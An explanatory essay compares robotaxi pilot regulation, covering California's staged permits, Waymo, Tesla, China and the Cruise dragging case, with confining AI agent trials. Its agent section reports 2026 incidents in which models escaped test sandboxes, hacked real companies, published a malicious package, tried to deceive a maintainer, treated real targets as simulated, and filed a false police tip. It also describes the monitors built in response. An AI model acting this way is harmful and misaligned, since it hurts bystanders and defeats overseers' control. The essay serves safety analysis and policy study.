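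The mileage is a minimum, and as the rule of three showed, 50,000 clean miles can't distinguish a good driver from a mediocre one. Large fleets can also reach it much faster than small ones. If each car drives 100 miles a day, a newcomer with ten cars needs 50 days to complete a stage, while a fleet of 4,000 could do it in three hours. The miles must be spread "throughout the operational design domain", which at least stops a company from completing them all on one quiet road.

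When applying for a driverless testing permit, the company also submits data on crashes, system failures and hard braking during the previous year of testing. When applying for driverless deployment, it reports any immobilisations as well.

The most demanding document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. It has to explain, for example, how testing covers both known and unknown dangerous situations, and how long messages take to travel between a car and its remote assistants. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, the federal regulator has only encouraged companies to publish safety assessments, and most companies have responded with general descriptions of their products.

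The company submits a description of its safety case and doesn't have to include all the underlying evidence, which the California DMV thought could be too technical and voluminous. The DMV can ask for more and may consult outside experts, but it makes the decision itself. To approve deployment, it must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Inside Global Tech notes that the rules don't define the phrase. The rules also let the DMV decide whether a testing application is sufficient. A company therefore knows how many test miles it must drive but not what safety performance the DMV will require.

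Extending an approved domain to a new area or type of road takes less testing. A light vehicle needs only 25,000 more miles and an updated safety case. By the rule of three, 25,000 miles without a crash are consistent with a rate as high as 120 crashes per million miles. The lower requirement makes sense only if experience in the old domain counts as evidence about the new one.

### Ordering a fleet out of an area

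Since July 2026, local emergency officials in California have been able to change the geofence. A police officer, firefighter or dispatcher can send a company an address, junction or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area for as long as the official specifies. Companies must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. According to SFCTA, Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case during the blackout.

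The company must issue its instruction within two minutes, but the limit doesn't cover how long the cars take to leave. A car waiting for a remote assistant at a junction where the traffic lights are out may be unable to obey. The order also has to reach the car, and the blackout disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The article warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire. California requires a backup communications network and a plan for losing the connection, but a major disaster could disable both networks at once.

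### Waymo's expansion

Waymo has extended its domain in several ways over the years, removing the test driver, adding cities and moving on to faster roads.

| Date | Place | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Phoenix suburbs | Selected members of the public ride with a test driver aboard |
| 2020 | Phoenix suburbs | Public rides with nobody at the wheel |
| August 2023 | San Francisco | State approval for paid driverless rides across the city, day and night |
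| November 2024 | Los Angeles | Driverless rides open to everyone |
| March and June 2025 | Austin, then Atlanta | Driverless rides through Uber's app |
| November 2025 | Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area | Public rides on freeways |
| September 2026 | Denver, San Diego and Tampa | Driverless rides open to the public |
| October 2026 | Five regions, including San Diego | Nearly 250 square miles added |
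| November 2026 | California | The DMV bans Waymo's cars from freeways |

The first step, removing the test driver in Phoenix, took about three years. In September 2026, Waymo opened service in three cities at once, bringing its total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gradually admitted riders from the tens of thousands who had signed up. Less than two months later, Waymo was already enlarging its service area in several places, including San Diego (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

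Waymo's fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to about 4,000 in October 2026. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo doesn't disclose the exact number in each city, so *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) relies on estimates by Bloomberg. People in a given city therefore can't easily find out how many driverless cars are on their roads.

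Driverless service reached freeways five years after the first driverless public rides, and freeways have caused the clearest setback. By November 2026, Waymo had resumed the freeway service it paused in spring, but the DMV then banned it from California's freeways over further work-zone incursions. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the DMV called the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

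Under the DMV's rules, an "imminent hazard" exists when severe injury is substantially likely if the cars keep operating as before during an investigation. In that case, the DMV can immediately reduce a company's fleet, hours, area or types of road, or order it to put a person back in the car. Because the domain is divided into separate conditions, the DMV could bar the cars from freeways and still allow service on city streets.

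### Tesla's pilot in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025 with a small number of cars, a limited area and invited riders. An employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor, who could stop the car but had no steering wheel. When Tesla added highways a few months later, it moved the monitor to the driver's seat for those trips. In January 2026 it began offering some rides with no monitor aboard.

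California's first stage requires a test driver who sits in the driver's seat and can take over immediately, so a monitor in the passenger seat falls somewhere between that stage and the second, driverless testing. Under California's rules, Tesla would have needed 50,000 miles with a test driver and then a driverless testing permit to run the Austin pilot. Texas had no such requirement when the pilot began. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla has offered rides with a human driver who uses its driver-assistance software. Waymo, a competitor that would benefit from the restriction, told the Public Utilities Commission that companies shouldn't be allowed to call this kind of service a robotaxi.

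By early 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin to the federal regulator and asked it to withhold the company's descriptions of them. The number means little without the mileage, and the monitors make it even harder to interpret because nobody outside Tesla knows how many more crashes would have happened without them. Waymo tested with a driver first and then without one, which gives a cleaner comparison between the two stages.

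### City permits in China

China also moves companies through stages, city by city. In October 2026, the carmaker Xpeng received a licence for "demonstration operations" of its robotaxis in Guangzhou. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) calls this stage the last major test before approval for commercial service. Unlike test cars in California, Xpeng's cars may carry paying passengers. According to Monika's *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (2026), the licence covers the whole city, and Xpeng will use it to test its business model as well as its technology.

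China's national government can stop this process everywhere at once. On March 31, 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze simultaneously in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) reported that police suspected a system failure, which had apparently triggered safety stops. There were minor collisions but no injuries. A few weeks later, the government suspended new permits nationwide, so companies couldn't enlarge their fleets, start new tests or enter more cities (Fortune, 2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that the government had lifted the suspension by late July.

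In both Wuhan and San Francisco, a stop that would have been reasonable for one car became dangerous when many cars stopped at the same time. A trial with a few cars could hardly have shown this.

### Does a pilot limit harm?

A small fleet does less damage while engineers find and fix a fault. Suppose new software crashes ten times as often as the average US vehicle, or about 33 times per million miles. If each car drives 100 miles a day, a pilot with 20 cars would have a crash about every 15 days, and the company could investigate each one before the next, while a fleet of 4,000 would have about 13 crashes a day.

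A small area also lets everyone learn the conditions. Engineers can map every junction, test drivers can get to know the difficult ones, and the company can train local fire crews. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders.

But a pilot's familiar conditions also make its results harder to apply elsewhere. A company that has mastered one city's junctions hasn't shown how its cars handle unfamiliar ones, and a summer pilot doesn't test driving in snow. Waymo's record suggests that some skills transfer well, because its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in both Phoenix and San Francisco, whose streets are very different. Stopping for a pedestrian is presumably much the same task in either city. Skills transferred less well to freeway work zones, even after many millions of miles on city streets.

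Waymo relied on this kind of transfer in its filing to the Public Utilities Commission. The commission had asked whether companies that change their domain should have to attest again to 30 days of road experience. Waymo answered that this made sense for newcomers but not for "expansions and other incremental modifications" by companies that had already proved their cars on the road. Waymo's argument seems right for adding a few more streets of a familiar kind. It is less convincing for freeways, where a closed ramp or a mistaken stop has different consequences, and for a much larger fleet, which can overwhelm its remote assistants even if every street is familiar.

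It would make sense to focus new testing on whatever has changed. A company that adds freeways could drive much of its 25,000 miles around ramps and roadworks, and one that quadruples its fleet could rehearse its response to a blackout. California's list of changes requiring approval includes new areas, roads and hours but not a larger fleet, even though the blackout exposed a problem of scale.

### Consent of residents

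The people in the pilot area bear most of the risk, and nobody asks for their individual consent. Robotaxi companies in California must have a plan for informing passengers and obtaining their consent, and a passenger can also choose another taxi. A cyclist beside the car can only avoid the risk by staying out of the area.

Local governments have little more say. Before testing driverless cars, a company must tell the local authorities in writing which roads it will use, when it will start and how many cars it will run, but it doesn't need their agreement. San Francisco's transport and fire officials reported dozens of cases of robotaxis stopping and blocking traffic before the state approved wider service there, according to Fortune (2025).

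A defender of pilots could reply that nobody consents individually to sharing the road with other drivers. States let teenagers learn to drive on public streets, and no trial could start if every resident had a veto. Residents also benefit if the cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, as Waymo's injury data suggest. And an elected state government approved the rules, which is how societies usually handle risks when they can't ask each person for consent.

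These replies are good arguments against requiring individual consent, but they don't justify leaving out the city. A learner driver puts a few people at risk and gets a benefit that nearly everyone else has had. A robotaxi company chooses one area for its own reasons, exposes the people there to the risk first, and uses the results to sell rides elsewhere. The safety record also couldn't have reassured people in the first pilot areas, because it didn't exist yet.

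A city could have a stronger role without giving each resident a veto. It might set operating hours, limit the number of cars near hospitals and fire stations, or require a plan for blackouts before the fleet grows. California gives local officials some of this power through geofencing, but only during an emergency.

Any such role would depend on information. The Public Utilities Commission requires companies to disclose their operational design domains for full deployment, and it asked whether to require the same in its pilot programme. Waymo objected that the DMV already describes the domains on its website. At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's supervisors asked how long Waymo's disabled cars had blocked traffic during the blackout and how many remote operators the company had for each car. Waymo's representatives declined to answer either question.

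## Confining an AI agent's trial on live systems

A self-driving car that stays inside its geofence can't hit anyone outside it. An AI agent has no position on a map, so a developer testing one on live systems has to limit it in other ways. Several kinds of software boundary can partly replace a geofence, but a series of accidents in 2026 showed how they fail.

### Six boundaries for an agent

Suppose the online shop wants to try a new agent on real orders. It can set six kinds of limit.

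| Boundary | What it limits | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Network access list | The websites and servers the agent's computer can connect to | The shop's own systems and one parcel company |
| Limited account | The records and functions that the agent's login opens | Orders, but not staff files |
| Spending cap | How much money the agent can move | $100 a refund and $2,000 a day |
| Permitted actions | The kinds of tool call that the software will carry out | Drafting an email, but not sending it |
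| Chosen users | The people who can give the agent work | 200 customers who signed up |
| Time limit | How long each run, or the whole trial, can last | Office hours for six weeks |

Together, these limits are closer to a car's operational design domain than to its geofence, because they combine several kinds of condition. They confine the agent only if software outside it enforces them. If the shop just writes "never refund more than $100" in the agent's instructions, the agent can misread the rule or find a reason to ignore it, whereas a payment system that refuses larger refunds blocks them regardless of the agent's reasoning.

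A limit on each copy of an agent can also allow far more in total than it appears to. A cap of $2,000 a day is modest for a single agent, but 500 copies with the same cap could together pay out $1 million a day, so the shop also needs a cap on the total.

### Why none of them works like a line on a map

An access list controls which computers an agent can contact, but not who receives what the agent sends there. A website on the list might have public pages that the agent needs to read, and also a form that sends messages to a stranger. If the list includes the shop's email server, the agent can write to anyone with an email address.

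Public uploads can spread even further. An agent allowed to download code from a public library may also be able to publish code there, and strangers' computers can install that code before anyone has looked at it.

The other limits have similar gaps. The shop can choose which customers give the agent work, but one of them can ask it to send a complaint to a landlord who hasn't joined the trial. A time limit stops the agent from doing more but doesn't recall what it has already sent. Spending caps are probably the closest to a map boundary, because spending can be totalled and a bank can refuse a payment, but they cover only one kind of harm.

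Developers can partly confine a trial by deciding for each site whether the agent may only read or may also write. Reading isn't always harmless, but an agent that can't submit anything is much less likely to affect a stranger.

### The accidents of 2026

| Test | What failed | When it happened | When the tester found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | A service inside the sandbox gave a way out | July 8 to 19 | July 19 | July 21 |
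| Anthropic's hacking exercises, three cases | The sandbox had an internet connection by mistake | April onwards | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic's hacking exercises, fourth case | The same mistake | January | August | September 9 |
| The UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises | Testers had granted open internet access on purpose | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | August 4 |
| Anthropic's web tasks, false police tip | The agent could submit real forms | July 18 | By October 7, when Anthropic told the police | October 9 |

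Most of these were tests of hacking ability, and the testers had switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions. The accidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do such things, but better evidence about the boundaries, because in most of the tests someone had thought about containment beforehand.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark that measures how well models can attack software. OpenAI ran it on computers with no direct internet connection. The computers could install software only through a package service, a store of ready-made code that OpenAI hosted and that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in the service and used it to get onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the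 answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also took control of a customer's application at another cloud company, used four accounts on other services, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

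The same boundary had already failed in late May, when agents in training reached the internet through the package service. An internal team noticed some of this activity, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know how much it mattered. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its tests, and by July 8 the agents had found another way through. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test.

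### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own agents had ever left a test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found three cases. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, built by an outside company, Irregular, in which it had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

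In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used passwords from that system to go further into the company's network. In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

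Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations before publishing its report. Neither had noticed anything.

The search had also missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

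The first three cases involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those searched. Many of the runs searched may never have had a connection, so that figure is little help in predicting how an agent behaves once it has one.

### Internet access that testers granted on purpose

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests with seven models to compare two simulated networks. It gave every agent open internet access so that it could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the volunteer who maintained it into approving the change. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges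 that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because somebody was alert.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The runs were supposed to be independent, but open internet access connected them. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up.

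On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour, but the activity had already been going on for three days.

### A tip to the Philadelphia police

The October cases were milder and more relevant to ordinary agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and working around limits on its web tool. Claude also used a basic flaw to run commands on someone's server. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic told each agency, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

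Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and then carry them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

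The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them almost twelve weeks later, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. A spam filter that Anthropic didn't control kept detectives from losing time on the tip. The test also shows that an access list would have helped little, because the site was public and harmless to read, and somebody checking a list of random webpages could easily have approved it.

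### A missing boundary, a loose one, and a model that misread its surroundings

The boundary was missing in Anthropic's four hacking cases. A fairly simple remedy is for a tester to try to reach the internet from the test machine before each run.

AISI's boundary allowed too much. The agents needed to download tools, but nothing limited them to downloading. AISI says it had accepted that risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. A software boundary that is adequate for one model may therefore be too weak for the next. California requires driverless car companies to get new approval before they operate on a new type of road, and a developer could similarly require new approval before running a more capable model in an old sandbox.

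OpenAI's sandbox was stricter. It allowed one exception, the package service, and the models broke through it. The exception mattered as much as the flaw, because breaking into a service with no connection of its own would have been much less useful.

These faults explain how the agents got out, but not why they attacked what they found, and Anthropic has changed its mind about the reason. In July it called its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs the model and its tools. Claude had been told that everything was simulated, so it treated real companies as part of the exercise. The newest of the three models had stopped when it identified its target as real, which Anthropic took as a reason for cautious optimism.

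In September, Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. It now described two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

The revision is based mainly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed what they saw. When Anthropic made the internet look more obviously real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results one at a time, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. In the original run, the model had taken the computers'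 date, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged.

The other models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was a legitimate target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that stopped in July carried on in most of the reruns, so the July result is a weaker reason for optimism than it first seemed.

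Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reached a similar conclusion from AISI's own case. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often argued, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Results for other companies' models were similar but less striking.

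Anthropic's first explanation was still partly right. The instructions were false, and one of them concerned a target with a real company's name. Anthropic also still thinks none of its four cases would have happened if the sandbox had been sealed as intended. But it seems wrong to conclude that describing the surroundings accurately would have been enough by itself, since Mythos 5 kept going after Anthropic made them clearer.

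Here the models used the idea that they were in a test to excuse actions they would otherwise have rejected. Developers usually worry about the opposite, that an agent will behave better when it recognises a test. It is therefore dangerous to tell an agent on a live system that nothing is real, even if the developer believes this.

Impossible tasks made matters worse in all three organisations' hacking tests. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the escaped agents discussed with each other. At AISI, faulty instructions sometimes led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. A persistent agent that can't find a solution within the rules has a reason to look for one outside them. But impossible tasks are only part of the explanation, because some agents in AISI's tests broke the rules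 even when they had everything they needed to succeed within them.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic now expects hacking tests to run without internet access by default (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. The company had relied mostly on the sandbox's configuration, and it wants several layers of protection so that one mistake isn't enough to break the confinement.

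One new layer checks each action before it happens. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, a classifier (a model trained to recognise such attempts) blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. This is closer to a geofence than ordinary monitoring is, because a car's route planner also rules out forbidden roads before the car sets off. Reading the previous day's log only shows what has already happened.

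Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own cases. But the company built the monitors after studying those cases, so the result doesn't show how well they would work in a different accident. The older checker in Claude Code would have stopped two of the three main cases.

Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to similar practices. They must confirm that each task has a solution, monitor runs as they happen, and tell the model which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the setting, such as "You do not have internet access." An instruction still applies if the agent finds that it has access, but a false claim leaves the agent to guess what else is false.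 Opus 4.7 attacked less often once it had clues that the attack was unauthorised, so clear limits probably help with at least some models.

OpenAI has been separating its test computers from the internet and from its other networks, so that a single compromised service doesn't give access to them. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time. It paused its riskiest hacking tests while making its changes and could resume most of its work by October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

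The October cases led Anthropic to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This restriction was broader than the practices Anthropic had introduced in August. Those were mainly for hacking tests, but the police tip came from a test in which nobody had asked the model to attack anything.

AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic adds that a model should behave well when the environment fails. Developers probably need both. They can check a network connection before a trial starts, but nobody yet has an equally dependable way to check a model's judgement.

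### The cost in realism

Isolation makes tests less informative. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and a test without it may underestimate what a model could do if misused. A sealed environment also contains more clues that it is a test. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risk.

The loss depends on the task, and for filling in forms it should be small. A developer could save a copy of the webpage, let the agent complete the form, and record what it would have submitted. The test would miss only what the website does after submission, which is often to display a thank-you message. Anthropic could have learned nearly everything it wanted to know about the Philadelphia page this way.

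The developer needs a tool that can't submit the form. According to Fortune, Anthropic disclosed another case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before that step.

The loss is larger for agents that deal with other people, because a copy of a supplier's website doesn't show how the supplier would answer an unusual request. Test accounts on the real service would help, and so would suppliers who have agreed to take part. Hacking tests partly measure how an agent uses the internet, so an access list that covers the tools an attacker would download is a compromise, because the test misses whatever the agent might have achieved with a site that nobody thought to list.

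Switching off safeguards also makes a test less realistic. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A test without those safeguards is useful for learning the most a model can do, but it is a poor guide to how often customers' agents would cause trouble. It is also considerably more dangerous than the product while it runs. It therefore needs the tightest boundary of all, but the test at AISI had one of the loosest.

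Confinement also takes time. OpenAI said in July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### Selected partners as a pilot

Once an agent leaves the developer's own computers, the developer confines the trial mainly by choosing who can use the agent. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic at first judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic and OpenAI have released models to selected partners before anyone else, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

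Giving selected partners access to an agent first is like a robotaxi company inviting its first riders. The developer knows who the partners are, can train them, and can withdraw access if something goes wrong. Partners also bring real tasks that no benchmark includes.

However, a small number of partners can still use an agent heavily. Suppose an agent makes a serious error once in 100,000 sessions. If 50 companies each run 2,000 sessions a day, there will be about one serious error a day. A pilot with 20 cars can't reach that volume of use. A developer who wants a small pilot has to limit sessions as well as partners.

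Invited partners also tend to be more skilled than later users and to watch the agent more closely. A developer could instead give a new version to a random 1% of ordinary users, which would be a representative sample. With a million sessions a day in total, the agent above would then make one serious error every ten days, compared with ten a day after full release. But these users haven't prepared for mistakes and may not know they are in a trial. It seems sensible to start with partners and then move to a random sample.

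Some partner programmes aren't pilots for a public release. Anthropic gives certain partners Claude Mythos 5 without its usual protections against use for hacking, partly so that they can use it for defence. Their experience shows how the model behaves when experts use it without those protections, but the public would get a different configuration. This is like testing a car with its speed limiter removed and selling it with the limiter fitted.

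In both kinds of programme, the developer chooses who gives the agent instructions, but the people who receive its emails or whose servers it contacts are no more selected than they would be after a general release.

### The EU's conditions for real-world tests

The EU AI Act, unusually, has rules for testing AI systems outside the laboratory. Articles 60 and 61 let developers test certain systems on real people before putting them on the market, subject to conditions.

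The developer must write a testing plan and send it to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products comply with the law. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules that out. The test can last up to six months, extendable by another six, and qualified people must oversee it. Participants must give informed consent beforehand and can leave at any time without giving a reason. The developer must tell them how to ask for a decision to be reversed or ignored. It must also be possible for the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions to be "effectively reversed and disregarded".

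These conditions cover few agents. Article 60, as the EU adopted it in 2024, applies to the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. The list would include an agent that ranks job applicants, but not the shop's refund agent or a general coding agent.

Articles 60 and 61 apply from August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date. In 2026, lawmakers agreed to postpone the main requirements for Annex III systems until December 2027, but those requirements are in a different chapter, and the delay doesn't appear to cover these two articles. The rules for testing an Annex III system therefore seem to apply well before most of the rules for selling one.

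The articles would probably not have covered any of the 2026 accidents, even if the tests had taken place in the EU. Hacking exercises and random web tasks aren't on the list. The Act also defines real-world testing as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and Anthropic and OpenAI thought their hacking tests were inside one. Because the rules depend on the developer's plan, they can't do much about a test that becomes live by mistake.

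### Consent and reversal for bystanders

Articles 60 and 61 suit a system that makes decisions about the trial's participants. If an agent ranks 300 job applicants, the employer has a list of everyone affected before the trial begins and can ask each of them for consent. A recruiter can also discard the ranking and start again.

Nobody knows beforehand who the bystanders to an agent's trial will be, so nobody can ask for their consent. The people who live in a robotaxi's pilot area are at least identifiable, and the robotaxi company can inform their city. The Act defines the subject of a test as a person who participates in it, which doesn't naturally describe bystanders such as a volunteer who opens an agent's malicious code proposal or a company whose computer installs a package.

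Reversal protects bystanders only slightly better. PyPI's security system removed Claude's package after about an hour, which stopped further installations but couldn't undo the 15 that had already happened. A company can change a stolen password but can't make the data it exposed private again. The false tip did no lasting damage, but only because the website had already discarded it. In all these cases the agent's developer depended on strangers to limit the harm, some of whom had to do work they had never agreed to.

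Consent and reversal help protect participants, but protecting bystanders depends mostly on prevention. A testing plan could list whom the agent may contact, and the software could block messages to anyone else. An organisation could also agree, for itself, to receive an agent's output. The Philadelphia police, for example, might have been willing to set up a separate inbox for test tips. That would protect detectives' time, but a developer could hardly ask the families of murder victims whether an agent may practise on their cases, so a trial like this should use an invented case.

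## Reporting incidents and suspending trials

When a boundary fails, someone outside the company has to find out, and someone has to be able to stop the trial. American companies that test self-driving cars must report their crashes to the government, and California can take away their permits. AI developers have much lighter duties, and most of what the public knows about the accidents of 2026 comes from reports developers chose to publish.

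### The federal order on crash reports

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order applies to named carmakers, suppliers and operators, and covers both self-driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. A company must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window includes crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact, which would otherwise go unreported.

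Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update after ten days. The third amendment, which took effect in June 2025, relaxed these requirements.

| Deadline | Self-driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or a truck had to tow a vehicle away | The same, except that a tow alone doesn't count |
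| The following month | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report |

The order was still in force when California adopted its own rules in April 2026, and Inside Global Tech notes that companies now have to satisfy both.

The data has other gaps besides the missing mileage. A carmaker can report a driver-assistance crash only if it learns of it, so makers whose cars transmit data automatically tend to report more crashes than makers who rely on customers' complaints. The order also covers only crashes, so during the San Francisco blackout a robotaxi could delay an ambulance for 40 minutes without its operator having to report it to NHTSA.

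Companies also write the reports themselves. NHTSA can demand more information and fine a company that leaves something out, but first it needs a reason to suspect that something is missing.

### California's powers over a permit

NHTSA can investigate defects and press for recalls, but it doesn't license self-driving cars, so it can't withdraw a licence. California's DMV does license them, and its 2026 rules gave it several new ways to intervene.

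Since July 1, 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which has 72 hours to respond. An ordinary ticket needs a driver, so police in San Bruno had nobody to ticket when they stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in 2025.

The California DMV can also formally ask a company for information about traffic violations, driving without the right permit or risky behaviour. It had wanted makers of driverless trucks to list every local road they would use, but dropped the requirement after the industry objected that such lists would be hard to maintain as fleets grew. The DMV reasoned that it could instead monitor the trucks through regular data reports and use these requests to ask about particular incidents.

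If a problem looks serious, the DMV can restrict a service without stopping it, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. It can limit the fleet's size and area, the cars' speed, and the weather they drive in. Before the new rules, it relied partly on persuasion. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation, and Cruise agreed.

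The DMV can still suspend or revoke a permit altogether, for example if it finds that the cars pose an unreasonable risk. Some of these powers may not survive. Inside Global Tech reports that the Teamsters union has promised to sue over the rules, that some politicians want to overturn them, and that federal law may override some of the requirements on car design.

### Cruise

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a downtown street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside. The robotaxi braked but ran her over and stopped on top of her.

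The car then moved again because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after a minor crash. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles an hour, before stopping again. The human driver fled, and firefighters had to free the woman, who was seriously injured.

Cruise could blame another driver for the crash, but its own software alone caused the dragging. Many of its employees knew this by the next morning. That day Cruise met officials from the DMV, NHTSA and the city. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The company left the dragging out of both its first report under the Standing General Order and the update ten days later. It had also shown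 journalists a clip that ended too early to include the dragging.

On October 24, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service. It said the cars were not safe for public roads and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's passenger service the same day. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city. In November, it recalled 950 cars to correct their software, and its chief executive resigned.

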